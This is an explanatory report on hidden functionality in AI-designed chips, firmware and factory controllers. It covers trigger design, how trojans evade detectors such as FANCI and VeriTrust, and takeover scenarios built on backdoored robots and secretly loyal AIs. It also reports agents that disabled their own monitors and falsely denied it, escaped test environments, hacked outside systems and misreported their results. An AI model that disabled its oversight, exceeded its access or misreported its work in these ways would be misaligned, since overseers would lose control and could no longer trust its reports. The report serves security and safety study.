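# Hidden functionality in AI-designed chips, firmware and industrial control systems

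## How chips, firmware and factory controllers are made, and where a hidden function can sit

Could an AI system that designs a chip, writes the software inside a device or maintains factory controllers add something that the owners would not find? Hardware security researchers have asked much the same question about human adversaries for some twenty years, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work. Hidden functionality is a function that a product's buyer did not ask for and its documents do not mention. The term "hardware trojan" is narrower and means a deliberate, concealed change to a chip. Such a change might leak an encryption key or make the chip ignore a command to stop.

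*LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes how language models now write chip designs and the programs that test them, which makes hidden functions a practical concern. Where a model could insert one, and who could notice it, depends on how chips, firmware and factory controllers are made.

### From specification to finished chip

A chip begins as a specification, a document that lists what the chip must do and its speed, size and power requirements. Its author could add something odd, and the only check is colleagues and customers reading it. Security studies rarely examine this stage. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), written for a German government agency, covers the whole supply chain but assumes that the specification is trustworthy.

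Designers turn the specification into RTL (register-transfer level), code usually written in a language called Verilog that describes which values the chip stores and how they change from one clock tick to the next. Few firms write all of it themselves. Most buy ready-made blocks from outside vendors, and some generate RTL automatically from a higher-level language such as C. An employee, a vendor or a doctored tool could add lines to the code; Sisejkovic and colleagues list a malicious text editor as one such tool. Verification engineers simulate the RTL on large numbers of test cases and measure which lines the tests have exercised. For some parts, they also use formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that the design meets a written specification. After this stage, the design takes forms that people can hardly read.

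A synthesis program next translates the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a cell library, a catalogue of standard building blocks that the factory often supplies. Someone could hide a function in either the program or the library. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, analysed several open-source design tools and found that outside libraries supplied about 90 per cent of the functions built into Yosys, a widely used synthesis program. They then mapped 717 possible routes from a compromised piece of software to a compromised chip design, and rated 60 of them highly feasible. These routes come from a model, and the team carried out only three.

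The usual check on synthesis is equivalence checking, in which another program tests whether the netlist still computes what the RTL describes. This can catch a gate that the synthesis tool added, but not anything that was already in the RTL, because the netlist would still match it. It can also miss a trojan inside a library cell, the kind covered in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026). A netlist names each cell by its type, so changing what is inside a cell doesn't change the netlist.

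Other programs then place each gate and route the wires. They produce the layout, a geometric drawing of the chip in a file format called GDSII. Engineers also add scan chains, extra wiring that lets a tester read the chip's internal state, often through a port called JTAG. Many firms send this work to an external design house, whose staff then have the complete design and can change it. For protection, the firm relies on other programs that compare the layout with the netlist and with the factory's manufacturing rules.

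The factory makes masks from the layout and prints the chip. Its employees could alter the layout, or alter the chemical treatment of existing transistors without changing the layout. Testers then probe the finished chips for manufacturing defects such as a broken wire. Tehranipoor (2021) points out in *Hardware Trojan*, a set of university lectures, that these tests do not target extra functions. After testing, a packaging firm could still add an antenna, and a distributor could swap the chip for another. A suspicious buyer can strip a chip down and photograph it layer by layer, but this is slow and expensive and destroys the sample.

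### Firmware and the factory floor

Most chips end up in devices that run firmware, which is software stored in the device that controls its hardware directly. Programmers write the source code, a compiler turns it into machine code, and the manufacturer adds a digital signature that a well-built device verifies before it accepts the code. Updates go through the same process for as long as the product is in service, so a hidden function can be added after delivery. Anyone who controls the source, the compiler or the build computer before the signing step can change what the device does. The usual defence is for colleagues to review the source and testers to run the compiled firmware. The signature shows only that the code came from the manufacturer, so it protects against outsiders but not against a hidden function written by the manufacturer's own AI system, which would be validly signed.

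In a factory, sensors measure things like temperature, pressure and speed and send the readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program, and sets the outputs that open valves or drive motors. Engineers write the program on an ordinary computer and load it into the PLC. Where a fault could kill someone, there is usually also a safety controller, a separate industrial computer whose only job is to shut the process down when it becomes dangerous.

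The maker of a sensor can falsify its readings through the firmware. The contractor who programs the plant and whoever maintains it later can both alter the PLC, and either may also have access to the safety controller. Plant engineers check the work by running the process, comparing the loaded program with an archived copy, and periodically tripping the safety system to see whether it acts. These checks are sensible for wear and mistakes but weaker against a program that runs normally during testing. Operators also see the process mostly through numbers that the controllers supply, a dependence that the Stuxnet malware exploited in Iran.

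### Triggers, payloads and covert channels

A trojan usually has a trigger, which is the rare input, state or signal that activates the hidden function, and a payload, which is what the function then does. The simplest triggers, called combinational, fire when certain signals inside the chip take certain values at the same moment. A sequential trigger needs a series of events over many clock ticks, so it contains a counter or other memory. Other triggers depend on temperature, a radio signal or elapsed time. *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (Krieg, 2023) explains that an attacker picks a condition that almost never occurs in normal operation, so that the payload stays dormant while engineers test the design. Some trojans have no trigger and run all the time, which makes them easier to catch.

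Krieg analyzes AES-T800, a trojan from a public collection that researchers use to test their detection tools. It sits in a circuit that encrypts data. According to its specification, the trojan activates once four particular 128-bit blocks have arrived for encryption in a fixed order. It then leaks part of the secret key while the circuit continues to produce correct encrypted output. The leak uses a covert channel, which is a way of passing information through something that has another purpose, such as the chip's power use or its timing. The trojan first mixes the key with a pseudo-random stream, so the leak looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know the stream.

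Whether an undocumented function is a trojan depends on why it was put there. If an inspector finds that a processor obeys an instruction absent from its manual, and that this instruction opens memory ordinary programs may not read, there are several possible explanations. A designer may have made a mistake in the circuit that decodes instructions, test engineers may have wanted a way to look inside early samples that nobody later removed, or somebody may have added it to use later. The same gates fit all three explanations, and a netlist does not record why a circuit exists. Sisejkovic and colleagues make intention part of the definition of a trojan, since without it the change is equivalent to a random fault, and they note that trojans consist of the same kind of circuitry as the rest of the chip.

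A chip's test port exposes internal data, so manufacturers often encrypt or destroy access to it before they sell the chip. A port that still works after sale may be an oversight, or an attacker may have left it open deliberately and made it look like one. To find out which, investigators can interview a human design team and read its old messages. If an AI designed the chip, they would have its logs and its own account of what it did, but that account might be unreliable because the AI would itself be a suspect.

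Whether a hidden function was left by accident or planted may not matter much to the buyer, since an attacker can use a forgotten test port as well as a planted one, but it matters a good deal to anyone searching for it. Tehranipoor observes that the search for bugs is bounded, because the specification lists what the chip must do and engineers can check each item. The search for planted functions has no such limit, because nobody has a list of everything a chip must not do.

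### Why testing misses a trigger

Suppose that a designer adds a circuit which watches a 64-bit input and fires on exactly one value. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.84 × 10^19. A tester who knows nothing about the trigger feeds in random values, a billion every second. Each try has one chance in 2^64 of hitting, so on average it takes 2^64 tries:

2^64 ÷ 10^9 per second ≈ 1.84 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 585 years.

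Trying each value once, in order, halves the average time to about 292 years. A year of random testing has about a 0.17 per cent chance of hitting the trigger.

A well-funded tester could search for a 64-bit trigger on a thousand chips in parallel, which would cut the average time to seven months. But the attacker can lengthen a trigger of this type, and each additional bit doubles the search while requiring roughly one more gate. A 128-bit trigger would still need only about 130 gates, on a chip that may have millions, and finding it by testing one chip would take about 10^22 years on average. The four blocks that activate AES-T800 total 512 bits.

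This difficulty also applies to circuits without a trojan. Tehranipoor gives the example of a circuit that adds two numbers and has, by his count, 65 bits of input. He rounds the number of combinations down to 10^18, assumes 100 million tests a second, and calculates that testing them all would take 317 years. Without the rounding, it would take about 11,700 years. Engineers therefore never test large circuits exhaustively, even for accidental errors. They test a small sample of inputs that they think will matter, and an attacker can choose a trigger outside that sample.

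The tester also has to notice when a test sets off the trigger. A payload that leaks a key through power use leaves every output correct, so the test passes. If the trigger is a radio signal, no pattern on the ordinary inputs will set it off.

These problems apply to blind testing, but engineers can also look for lines of RTL or gates that no test has ever exercised and treat those as suspicious. This is far more promising than guessing values, but someone then has to examine the suspicious part and understand it.

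### Who is under suspicion

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, dates the public discussion of hardware trojans to 2005. In February of that year the US Defense Department published *High Performance Microchip Supply*, a report by the Defense Science board, an outside advisory committee. Chip production was moving to East Asia, and the board worried that a foreign factory might add "Trojan horses" to parts for weapons. The American military bought only 1 or 2 per cent of the world's chips and had little influence on the industry. The board thought that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect such changes.

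It called chip design and mask making "very high risk" because both give direct access to the design files. But the department's Trusted Foundry Program, which was meant to deal with the problem, covered only the fabrication steps. There was little evidence behind the concern then, and there is still little now. As of 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed trojan in the wild, only allegations, such as the speculation that one caused a Syrian radar to miss an air strike. They add that a company that found a trojan might well not disclose it.

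Much of the research since then has kept the 2005 assumption that the attacker is an outside factory or supplier. *Hardware Trojans* (Xiao, Forte and colleagues, 2016), a review of the field's first decade, defines trojans as malicious changes by "untrusted third parties", which treats the designer as a victim. *ResiLogic* (2024) explicitly states that the designer is trusted. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) assumes that the finished design is benign, and excludes rogue employees, subverted design tools and malicious bought-in blocks.

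Some existing research does consider threats from a chip's own designers. Xiao and colleagues set out seven combinations of trusted and untrusted parties, and the chip's developer is untrusted in four of them. *Ten years of hardware Trojans* includes attacks by the in-house design team, and *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) allows for a malicious designer inside the organisation. These threats have had less attention than malicious factories, which Xiao and colleagues described as heavily studied.

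*LIB-TRAP* (2026) notes that detection often needs a golden reference. This is a version of the design or chip that inspectors trust to be clean and can compare others against, and an honest designer can provide it. Puschner and colleagues, for instance, photograph finished chips under an electron microscope and compare the images with the design files. This can reveal a trojan added by the factory, but not one added by the designer, because the design files already contain it.

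The specification can serve as the reference instead, as Tehranipoor suggests for bought-in blocks, but it is a poorer one because it seldom rules out additions. The same problem arises with circuit boards. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020) notes that a buyer who does not trust the board's design has no reference for identifying a malicious component.

The scoring scheme of Sisejkovic and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the threat changes when the designer is no longer trusted. They rate the effort of planting a tailored trojan as E = κ/τ and its potential impact as I = τ × δ. κ runs from 1 to 5 and measures how hard it is for the attacker to work out the design, with 1 for RTL. τ is 1 in a trusted workplace and 2 in an untrusted one, and δ is 2 if the attacker can edit the design directly and 1 otherwise. A rogue employee who edits RTL at the firm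 that owns the design scores E = 1 and I = 2, because that firm counts as trusted. The same employee in an untrusted workplace scores E = 0.5 and I = 4, the lowest effort and highest impact in their tables. These scores are judgments rather than measurements, and if anything they overstate the effort in the AI case, since a system that wrote the RTL doesn't need to work out the design.

An AI designer might insert a hidden function for reasons of its own, but it can also do so because an attacker has poisoned its training data. *RTLGuard* (2026) deals with models poisoned so that certain words in a request make them produce insecure or malicious RTL. The engineer who types the request and the company that runs the model may both be honest.

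An AI system may also check the design. If one model writes both the RTL and the tests, it can plant a trigger and write tests that never activate it. Even a model that plants nothing may carry a misunderstanding of the design into the tests. A second model from another developer would be a better check, provided the two do not share the same weaknesses.

Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a plot in which an insider reveals what a chip is for, a design house plants the trojan, a packaging firm adds the antenna that triggers it, and an employee of an aircraft maker installs the chip in a particular plane. They think such cooperation may be more likely than a lone attacker, but it takes a lot of planning and money, and any recruit might reveal the plot. Copies of one AI system working in several of those places would not need to be recruited, but they would still need a way to act on a common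 plan without leaving a trace in their logs.

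## The takeover scenario: machines sold with a hidden capability

A hidden function in one robot or factory controller could cause an accident or leak a secret, but an AI system would need to control a great many machines at once to take over a country. One way to get that control would be to sell people machines they want, which would work as promised for years but all contain the same dormant function.

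### The Doomcorp argument

George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone, challenged people who worry about AI to explain how it could end the world. *On George Hotz’s doomcorp idea*, a post by DaemonicSigil on the forum LessWrong, paraphrases the challenge. A company called Doomcorp wants to end the world using artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities. Hotz grants that Doomcorp can build an AGI much more capable than GPT-4, and that the AGI may end up running the company. The question is how Doomcorp could then end the world within 20 years.

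In DaemonicSigil's scenario, a company called Doomcorp sells military robots. Software is a large part of what makes robots difficult to build, so the company with the best AI would have a big advantage, and countries that want to be able to defend themselves would have to buy its robots. The robots contain a backdoor, a hidden function that lets someone other than the owner take control, and they start killing people when the AI sends a signal.

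DaemonicSigil predicts that Hotz would reply by pointing to competition. If there were many AI systems of similar strength, there would also be many robot companies, and different countries would buy from different ones. If one company's robots turned on their owners, the other companies' robots could fight them off.

Someone other than the manufacturer can also put a backdoor in a product. DaemonicSigil suggests that an AI could pay employees, break into a rival's computers or attack through a rival's suppliers. The post also suggests a more ambitious plan, in which the AI secretly corrupts operating systems so that they tamper with the training of other AI systems. The rivals' AIs would then share its values, leaving no independent robots to fight back.

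This answer shows that having many makers doesn't guarantee safety, but not that an AI could compromise many of them without getting caught. Suppose there are ten makers, each needs a separate operation, and each operation has a 10 per cent chance of discovery. The probability that all ten stay hidden is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. With thirty makers, it falls to about 4 per cent, and a single discovery would prompt everyone else to search.

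The calculation changes if the makers share a component or design tool. Competing robot companies may well buy the same motor controller or use the same synthesis program for their chips, in which case a single hidden insertion would reach all of their robots. Hotz's predicted reply therefore holds only to the extent that the supply chains are independent, which a buyer can't judge from the number of brands on sale.

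### Five conditions

For the scenario to work, an attacker has to meet five conditions. They apply equally to an AI system, a company or a government.

1. Access: the attacker can change the design, the tools that process it or the software that goes into the product. An AI that writes the RTL or the firmware already has this.
2. Survival: the hidden function passes review and testing before sale, and then stays undiscovered through years of use, repairs and accident investigations.
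3. Spread: the function reaches enough machines, in places that matter, to overwhelm whatever is left without it.
4. Trigger: the attacker can activate the function on most of those machines at the moment of its choosing, and nothing activates it earlier by accident.
5. Irreversibility: once the payload runs, people cannot switch off, repair or replace the machines before the harm is done.

Ordinary espionage needs much less than a takeover. A spy who wants one ministry's encryption keys needs access, survival and perhaps a trigger, but does not need spread, and it hardly matters if the ministry replaces the machine once the spy has the keys. A real case of a successful backdoor can therefore be good evidence for some of the conditions and no evidence for the others.

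Some of these requirements also conflict. Selling more machines spreads the hidden capability further, but it also gives more owners the chance to take one apart and find it. A radio trigger will not reach a robot whose radio the enemy is jamming, or a controller in a shielded room. A clock inside the chip needs no signal, but the attacker has to set the date during chip design and can't postpone it. Timing also affects whether people can reverse the takeover. If half the machines turned on their owners in the first hour and the rest over the following month, people would have time to disconnect most of the second half.

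Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions is mainly useful as a reminder that success at one stage is not success overall. Five conditions at 50 per cent each come to about 3 per cent, but that figure holds only if the conditions are independent and the attacker tries once. An attacker skilled enough to get a function past expert reviewers is probably also good at delivering triggers, and an AI that works on hundreds of products can try more than once.

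### Why use hardware at all?

An AI that already controls the software updates for a fleet of robots has little reason to tamper with their chips. It can send harmless updates for years and then send one that contains the attack. Until then there is nothing to find, and the attack needs no separate trigger because the update starts it. A hardware trojan, however, has to be ready long before it is used, its designer can't correct mistakes in it, and every machine sold contains evidence that the attacker can't delete.

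Hiding the function in hardware makes more sense for an attacker who expects to lose control of the software. The owner might wipe the robots and install another supplier's programs, or the developer might retrain or retire the AI. An army may refuse remote updates from the start. A function built into the chip would still work in each of these cases, and it could also interfere with any software that inspectors run on the chip to examine it.

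Cutting machines off from their maker is a good defence against malicious updates, but it gives an attacker a reason to try a hardware trojan, which is harder. It also makes the trojan's trigger more difficult to deliver. For delivery robots or cars that their makers update every few weeks, a malicious update seems much more likely. Attackers have the most reason to use a hardware trojan in weapons and industrial equipment, which owners often keep isolated and may use for decades. Firmware falls somewhere between the two, since it stays in place until someone replaces it, and on some devices nobody ever does.

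### Would separate AI systems cooperate?

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, addresses the same objection about a balance of power. Karnofsky calls the objection reasonable against many horror stories about new military technology, but he thinks it fails if AI systems collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, because the contest is then between all the AIs and all the humans. He imagines such AIs, among other things, working with people, some of them unwitting, to manufacture large numbers of robots with backdoors.

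Karnofsky openly assumes this cooperation. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate against them. He says only that the AIs could do this in many ways, such as by emailing each other. He describes what would follow from cooperation but leaves open how likely it is.

Karnofsky does, however, estimate how many copies of a human-level AI could run at once. He uses a rough estimate that training the first such AI takes 10^30 computing operations and running it takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, which is around 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for about a year each. He says this is more than a thousand times the number of people who work at Intel or Google. If many chip and robot companies used copies of one such system, their designs would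 come from the same AI, with the same aims, and the difficulty for the copies would be coordinating without being noticed.

An AI system that discovers a trojan planted by a rival developer's system could gain by reporting it, particularly if its own developer has trained it to look for trojans and rewards it for finding them. Concealment fails as soon as one capable inspector reports the trojan. However, the scenario requires fairly little cooperation, since a reviewing AI would only have to not report what it noticed.

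There is a little evidence that agents work together. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI found some of its agents had escaped restricted test environments, collaborated with other agents and tampered with company systems, and that some tried to conceal it. These agents all belonged to one developer and collaborated during tests, which is very different from keeping a secret across several companies for years.

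### When would it be too late?

Preparations for a takeover could look like ordinary business. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable, while hostile AIs mostly behave well and wait. He compares this to a revolution, in which people go from "not fighting" to "fighting" quickly once they see a chance to win together. In the Doomcorp story, the sales are real and the product is good, so an observer who studied only orders, prices and customer satisfaction could not tell whether it had a backdoor.

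This makes the hypothesis hard to test. A booming robot market is not evidence for it, so evidence has to come from the machines or from the behaviour of the AIs that design them.

The point of no return, the date after which people can no longer prevent the outcome, comes earlier as people grow more dependent on the affected machines. Inserting the function early does not by itself change that date. Suppose that the attack would come in 2040 and that replacing the machines would take six years. People who relied on replacement would have to begin by 2034, when nothing had yet gone wrong. If owners could instead disconnect the machines within a week and manage without them, they could wait until shortly before the attack. A backdoor in a luxury product is therefore much less dangerous than the same backdoor in equipment that runs the water supply. In either case, the time available helps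 only if someone finds the function before the deadline.

### When the AI is loyal to a person

The attacker may also be a human who uses AI systems to do the work. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee calls an AI secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests and its loyalty is difficult to uncover. The definition excludes AIs that develop bad goals by accident, AIs whose loyalty is visible to outside observers, and models that merely obey whoever types the right password.

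Banerjee argues that a sensible conspirator would wait. Giving a secret loyalty to Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2025, would have risked exposure for no real benefit, since the model wasn't capable enough to use it. It becomes worthwhile once an AI can stage a coup, persuade people with superhuman skill, or pass the loyalty on to its successors so that the conspirator doesn't have to repeat the crime with each new model. The same reasoning applies to hardware up to a point. A trojan planted ten years early could be discovered at any time before it is used, but chips take so long to design and deploy that an attacker can't wait until the last minute.

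AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes such a scenario in detail. In July 2027 the head of a fictional company, OpenBrain, has private access to a model that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. He gets a few compliant employees to grant him the access he lacks by claiming it is for a secret investigation into spies. With the monitoring off, copies of the model retrain the company's AIs on doctored data to make them loyal to him. Each generation of AIs passes this loyalty to the next. In late 2028 the Pentagon asks the newest generation to develop AI for autonomous weapons. It hides backdoors in key parts of the code, and the Pentagon fails to detect them.

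The CEO never uses those backdoors. The weapons are a reserve in case persuasion and politics fail. By August 2027 he already has what the story calls an "essentially winning position", because he controls the AIs that will build, audit and advise on everything else. On this account, the point of no return comes while the AI is being trained, more than a year before anyone puts a backdoor in a weapon.

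Assuming AI itself doesn't take over, the team's estimates of the chance that a CEO would use AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 per cent. Their scenario requires that one company has a commanding lead, its head wants power, developers can give AIs the goals they intend, and nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has. The team concedes that the last two conditions are in tension. If nobody can check an AI's goals, the CEO can't be sure that it is loyal to him, and they note that an AI exploiting him would look basically identical to a loyal one from the outside.

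If one person directs all the AIs, their cooperation isn't in doubt. That person's motive would also be easy to understand. But people leave witnesses, and the team thinks a suitably concerned government could prevent this kind of plot much more easily than it could prevent AIs from developing bad goals of their own.

### How current AI systems behave

In October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had weakened the systems meant to catch misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and later treated this as a reason to disable automatic alerts to the security team. The other was moving a program to a new setup and removed its own monitor so that the result would match a reference version. It then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed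 the monitor. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI did not know whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring, and said that it had no "satisfying explanation". Overzealousness would be less worrying, but an agent that drops a safety check while copying firmware, and then denies it, still leaves the buyer of an AI-designed machine with an unsafe product.

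Agents had behaved worse in the summer, when some broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time and a task that might be impossible. That is more consistent with agents determined to finish their task than with agents following a long-term plan. A hardware trojan would become useful years after the task was over, so willingness to cheat on the current task is weak evidence of willingness to plant one.

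The closest incident to a trojan occurred during a hacking test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attempted a supply-chain attack, reaching for its target through something the target relied on. The people it attacked were real and had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes reruns of the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results. Unlike the takeover scenario, the incident involved an attack through software, by a model that was working on a hacking task.

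None of these incidents shows an AI system planting a hardware trojan on its own initiative. Models have written trojans into chip designs in experiments, but researchers had told them to.

This is reassuring only to the extent that anyone can measure what AI systems are inclined to do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) also rates the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" as low. That category seems to include secret loyalties.

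The evaluation group METR reviewed the misalignment section that October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. A reassurance based on limited ability applies to the models of mid-2026 and whatever they have designed, but not to more capable models that design the next generation of chips.

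Another weakness of behavioural tests is that models increasingly show awareness that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes work in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a narrower figure from Anthropic, which looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice and found them in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

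A small experiment suggests that a model may cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave another Anthropic model a task with a tempting shortcut. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. While checking the results, peralice at first thought the automatic grader had wrongly marked some runs as cheating, because the model's explanations sounded honest, but the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

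Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores may only mean that training taught the models to game the benchmarks. An obvious experiment is to have a model design several hundred chips without mentioning trojans, and then search the designs for them. Finding none could mean that the model planted none, that it recognised the test and held back, or that the searchers missed the ones it planted.

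## Hidden logic in chip source code, and the tools built to find it

Researchers can plant trojans themselves and measure how often searchers miss them, which is easier than measuring what an AI system is inclined to do. They have planted trojans since at least 2008, mostly in RTL source code. Several times, someone has built a detector and someone else has then built a trojan that it misses.

### The Illinois Malicious Processor

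Early research on trojans mostly considered simple attacks, in which the hidden circuit had one fixed task. In 2008 *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, by King, Tucek and colleagues, presented processors with added hardware that could support many attacks. The team called them Illinois Malicious Processors, after their university. The university's own account, Siebel School's *Research Team Develops Malicious Hardware* (2009), reports that the team implemented two such designs in a real system and describes the amount of extra hardware as "surprisingly low".

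One drawback of hardware trojans is that their designer can't change plans once the factory has made the chip. A trojan that provides only a general way in avoids this, because an attacker can decide years later how to use it. The trojan's circuits also sit below the operating system and every security program that runs on it, so ordinary software defences can't be relied on to stop an attack that uses those circuits.

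The attacker then needs some way to use the hidden hardware. In Krieg's example, a processor has secret instructions that ordinary programs would almost never call because no manual lists them, so the attacker may also have to get a malicious program onto the machine. Krieg still considers a combined hardware and software attack more plausible than one purely in hardware, because a full attack in hardware takes up a lot of circuitry. A human attacker would need two separate break-ins for this, while an AI system that writes both a processor and its firmware would already have access to both.

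### Looking for logic that does nothing

A trojan has to stay dormant while engineers test the chip, so it must contain logic that contributes nothing, or almost nothing, to the chip's normal work. The detectors of the early 2010s searched for such logic. *DeTrust*, by Zhang, Yuan and Xu, explains these tools with a circuit small enough to check by hand.

The original circuit has two inputs, d1 and d2, and its output f is 1 only when both are 1. A trojan adds two trigger inputs, t1 and t2. When both of those are 1, the circuit ignores d1 and simply copies d2 to the output. In logical notation:

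f = d2 AND (d1 OR (t1 AND t2)).

Four inputs have 16 possible combinations, and the trojan changes the output in only one of them, where d1 is 0 and the other three are 1.

Hicks and colleagues published the first of these detectors, unused circuit identification (UCI), in 2010. While engineers run their tests, UCI compares pairs of signals in which one depends on the other. If the two stay equal throughout, UCI flags the circuitry between them, because it had no visible effect and a plain wire could have replaced it. In the example, the original circuit's result equals the final output unless the trigger fires, so UCI flags the trojan between them if the trigger never fires during the tests.

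An even simpler method flags every line of code that the tests never reached. Zhang and colleagues note that this catches a surprisingly large share of the trojans in Trust-Hub, the public collection that AES-T800 comes from.

UCI's results depend on how the designer writes the circuit, so they can differ for two trojans that do the same thing. In 2011 Sturton and colleagues showed how to construct trojans that UCI misses, and Zhang's group did so as well.

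VeriTrust, which Zhang's group introduced in 2013, depends less on how the circuit is written. It records which combinations of inputs occurred during testing and treats the rest as unknown. It then checks whether each input is needed to reproduce the circuit's output in the tests. In the example, if no test set both t1 and t2 to 1, the tests could have covered only 12 combinations, and "d1 AND d2" gives the circuit's output for all of them without using t1 or t2. VeriTrust therefore flags those two inputs as possible triggers. It also flags some harmless inputs, because no set of tests covers everything that a circuit legitimately does.

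Waksman and colleagues' FANCI, also from 2013, needs no tests. It calculates a control value for each input, which is the fraction of all combinations in which flipping that input would change the output:

control value = (combinations in which flipping the input changes the output) ÷ (all combinations).

Flipping t1 changes the output only when d1 is 0 and both d2 and t2 are 1. This happens in 2 of the 16 input combinations, so t1's control value is 0.125, as is t2's. The legitimate inputs d1 and d2 have values of 0.375 and 0.625. The average of the four is 0.3125, and FANCI flags the output if the user sets the cut-off above this average.

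A longer trigger is harder to hit by random testing but easier to detect with FANCI. If the same circuit had 64 trigger inputs instead of two, random testing would take centuries to hit the trigger, but the control value of each input would be 2^−65, or about 3 × 10^−20, which is conspicuously low.

FANCI does not use tests, so it also works when the buyer doesn't trust the people who wrote them. This would be useful if one AI system had written both the chip and its tests. UCI and VeriTrust both depend on an honest testing team. But Zhang and colleagues point out that not using tests also helps an attacker, who can run FANCI on the trojan before delivery and see whether it raises an alarm, without having to guess the buyer's tests.

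FANCI and VeriTrust each flagged every Trust-Hub trojan their developers tried. In DeTrust (2014), Zhang and colleagues changed the triggers of existing trojans without changing their malicious behaviour. The modified trojans evaded both tools, as well as UCI and ordinary testing. One demonstration attacked a processor. The team also described ways to extend FANCI and VeriTrust to catch the new trojans, but these need a great deal of computation, and the team thought there was no easy fix.

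The tools failed because they measure features associated with dormancy rather than dormancy itself. Every trojan with a trigger has to stay dormant during tests, but it does not have to produce a pair of equal signals, a redundant input or a low control value. Those were features of the trojans built until then. An attacker who knows which feature a tool measures can design a trojan without it.

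Such a trojan can still be detected. With FANCI, a user can raise the cut-off until the tool flags the trojan, but it will then also flag many ordinary circuits, all of which engineers have to inspect. Zhang and colleagues describe a successful trojan as one that resembles normal logic so closely that any search that finds it also produces many false alarms. A formal proof could in theory establish whether a circuit contains a trojan, but they considered a full proof infeasible for large circuits.

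### What the detectors practise on

Researchers need examples of hidden logic to build a detector, but real ones are not available. The closest case Zhang and colleagues cite is an undocumented key that Skorobogatov and Woods found in a military-grade FPGA, a type of chip whose logic the customer configures after buying it. The key let an attacker extract the configuration and change sensitive data. The manufacturer said it used the key for failure analysis. Without confirmed examples, researchers have relied on the artificial trojans in Trust-Hub for more than a decade.

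Krieg examined 83 of the collection's 106 designs in 2023 and concluded that only three were genuine hardware trojans. He counted a design only if its trojan met all four of his requirements: it works as specified (correctness); it harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system and an attacker can activate it (maliciousness); it stays hidden during design and testing (stealthiness); and it survives translation into gates (persistence).

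Many of the trojans failed on persistence because the malicious part was written in a form that synthesis tools can't turn into hardware. The encryption trojan AES-T800 fails on stealthiness because its folder contains five files that are missing from the clean version, including one called "Trojan_Trigger". A customer who compared the files with the documentation would notice them immediately.

A design that fails Krieg's strict test may still be useful for some purposes. FANCI analyses logic and ignores file names, so AES-T800 may be a fair test for it. But a detector that reads source code as text could get the answer from the name. A good Trust-Hub score is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for a tool like FANCI, and for either one it is little evidence that the detector would find a careful attacker's trojan.

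Many newer detectors use machine learning to tell infected circuits from clean ones, and these detectors may themselves have backdoors. Training one takes a lot of computing power, so some firms pay a cloud provider to do it or use a model that someone else has trained. In 2022 Pan and Mishra showed, in *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, how a dishonest supplier could insert a backdoor. Using 50 netlists from Trust-Hub, they trained a detector that classified 98.5 per cent of normal samples correctly. They then added a hidden component that reversed the detector's classification of any circuit with a secret structural signature. The signature did not affect what the circuit computed.

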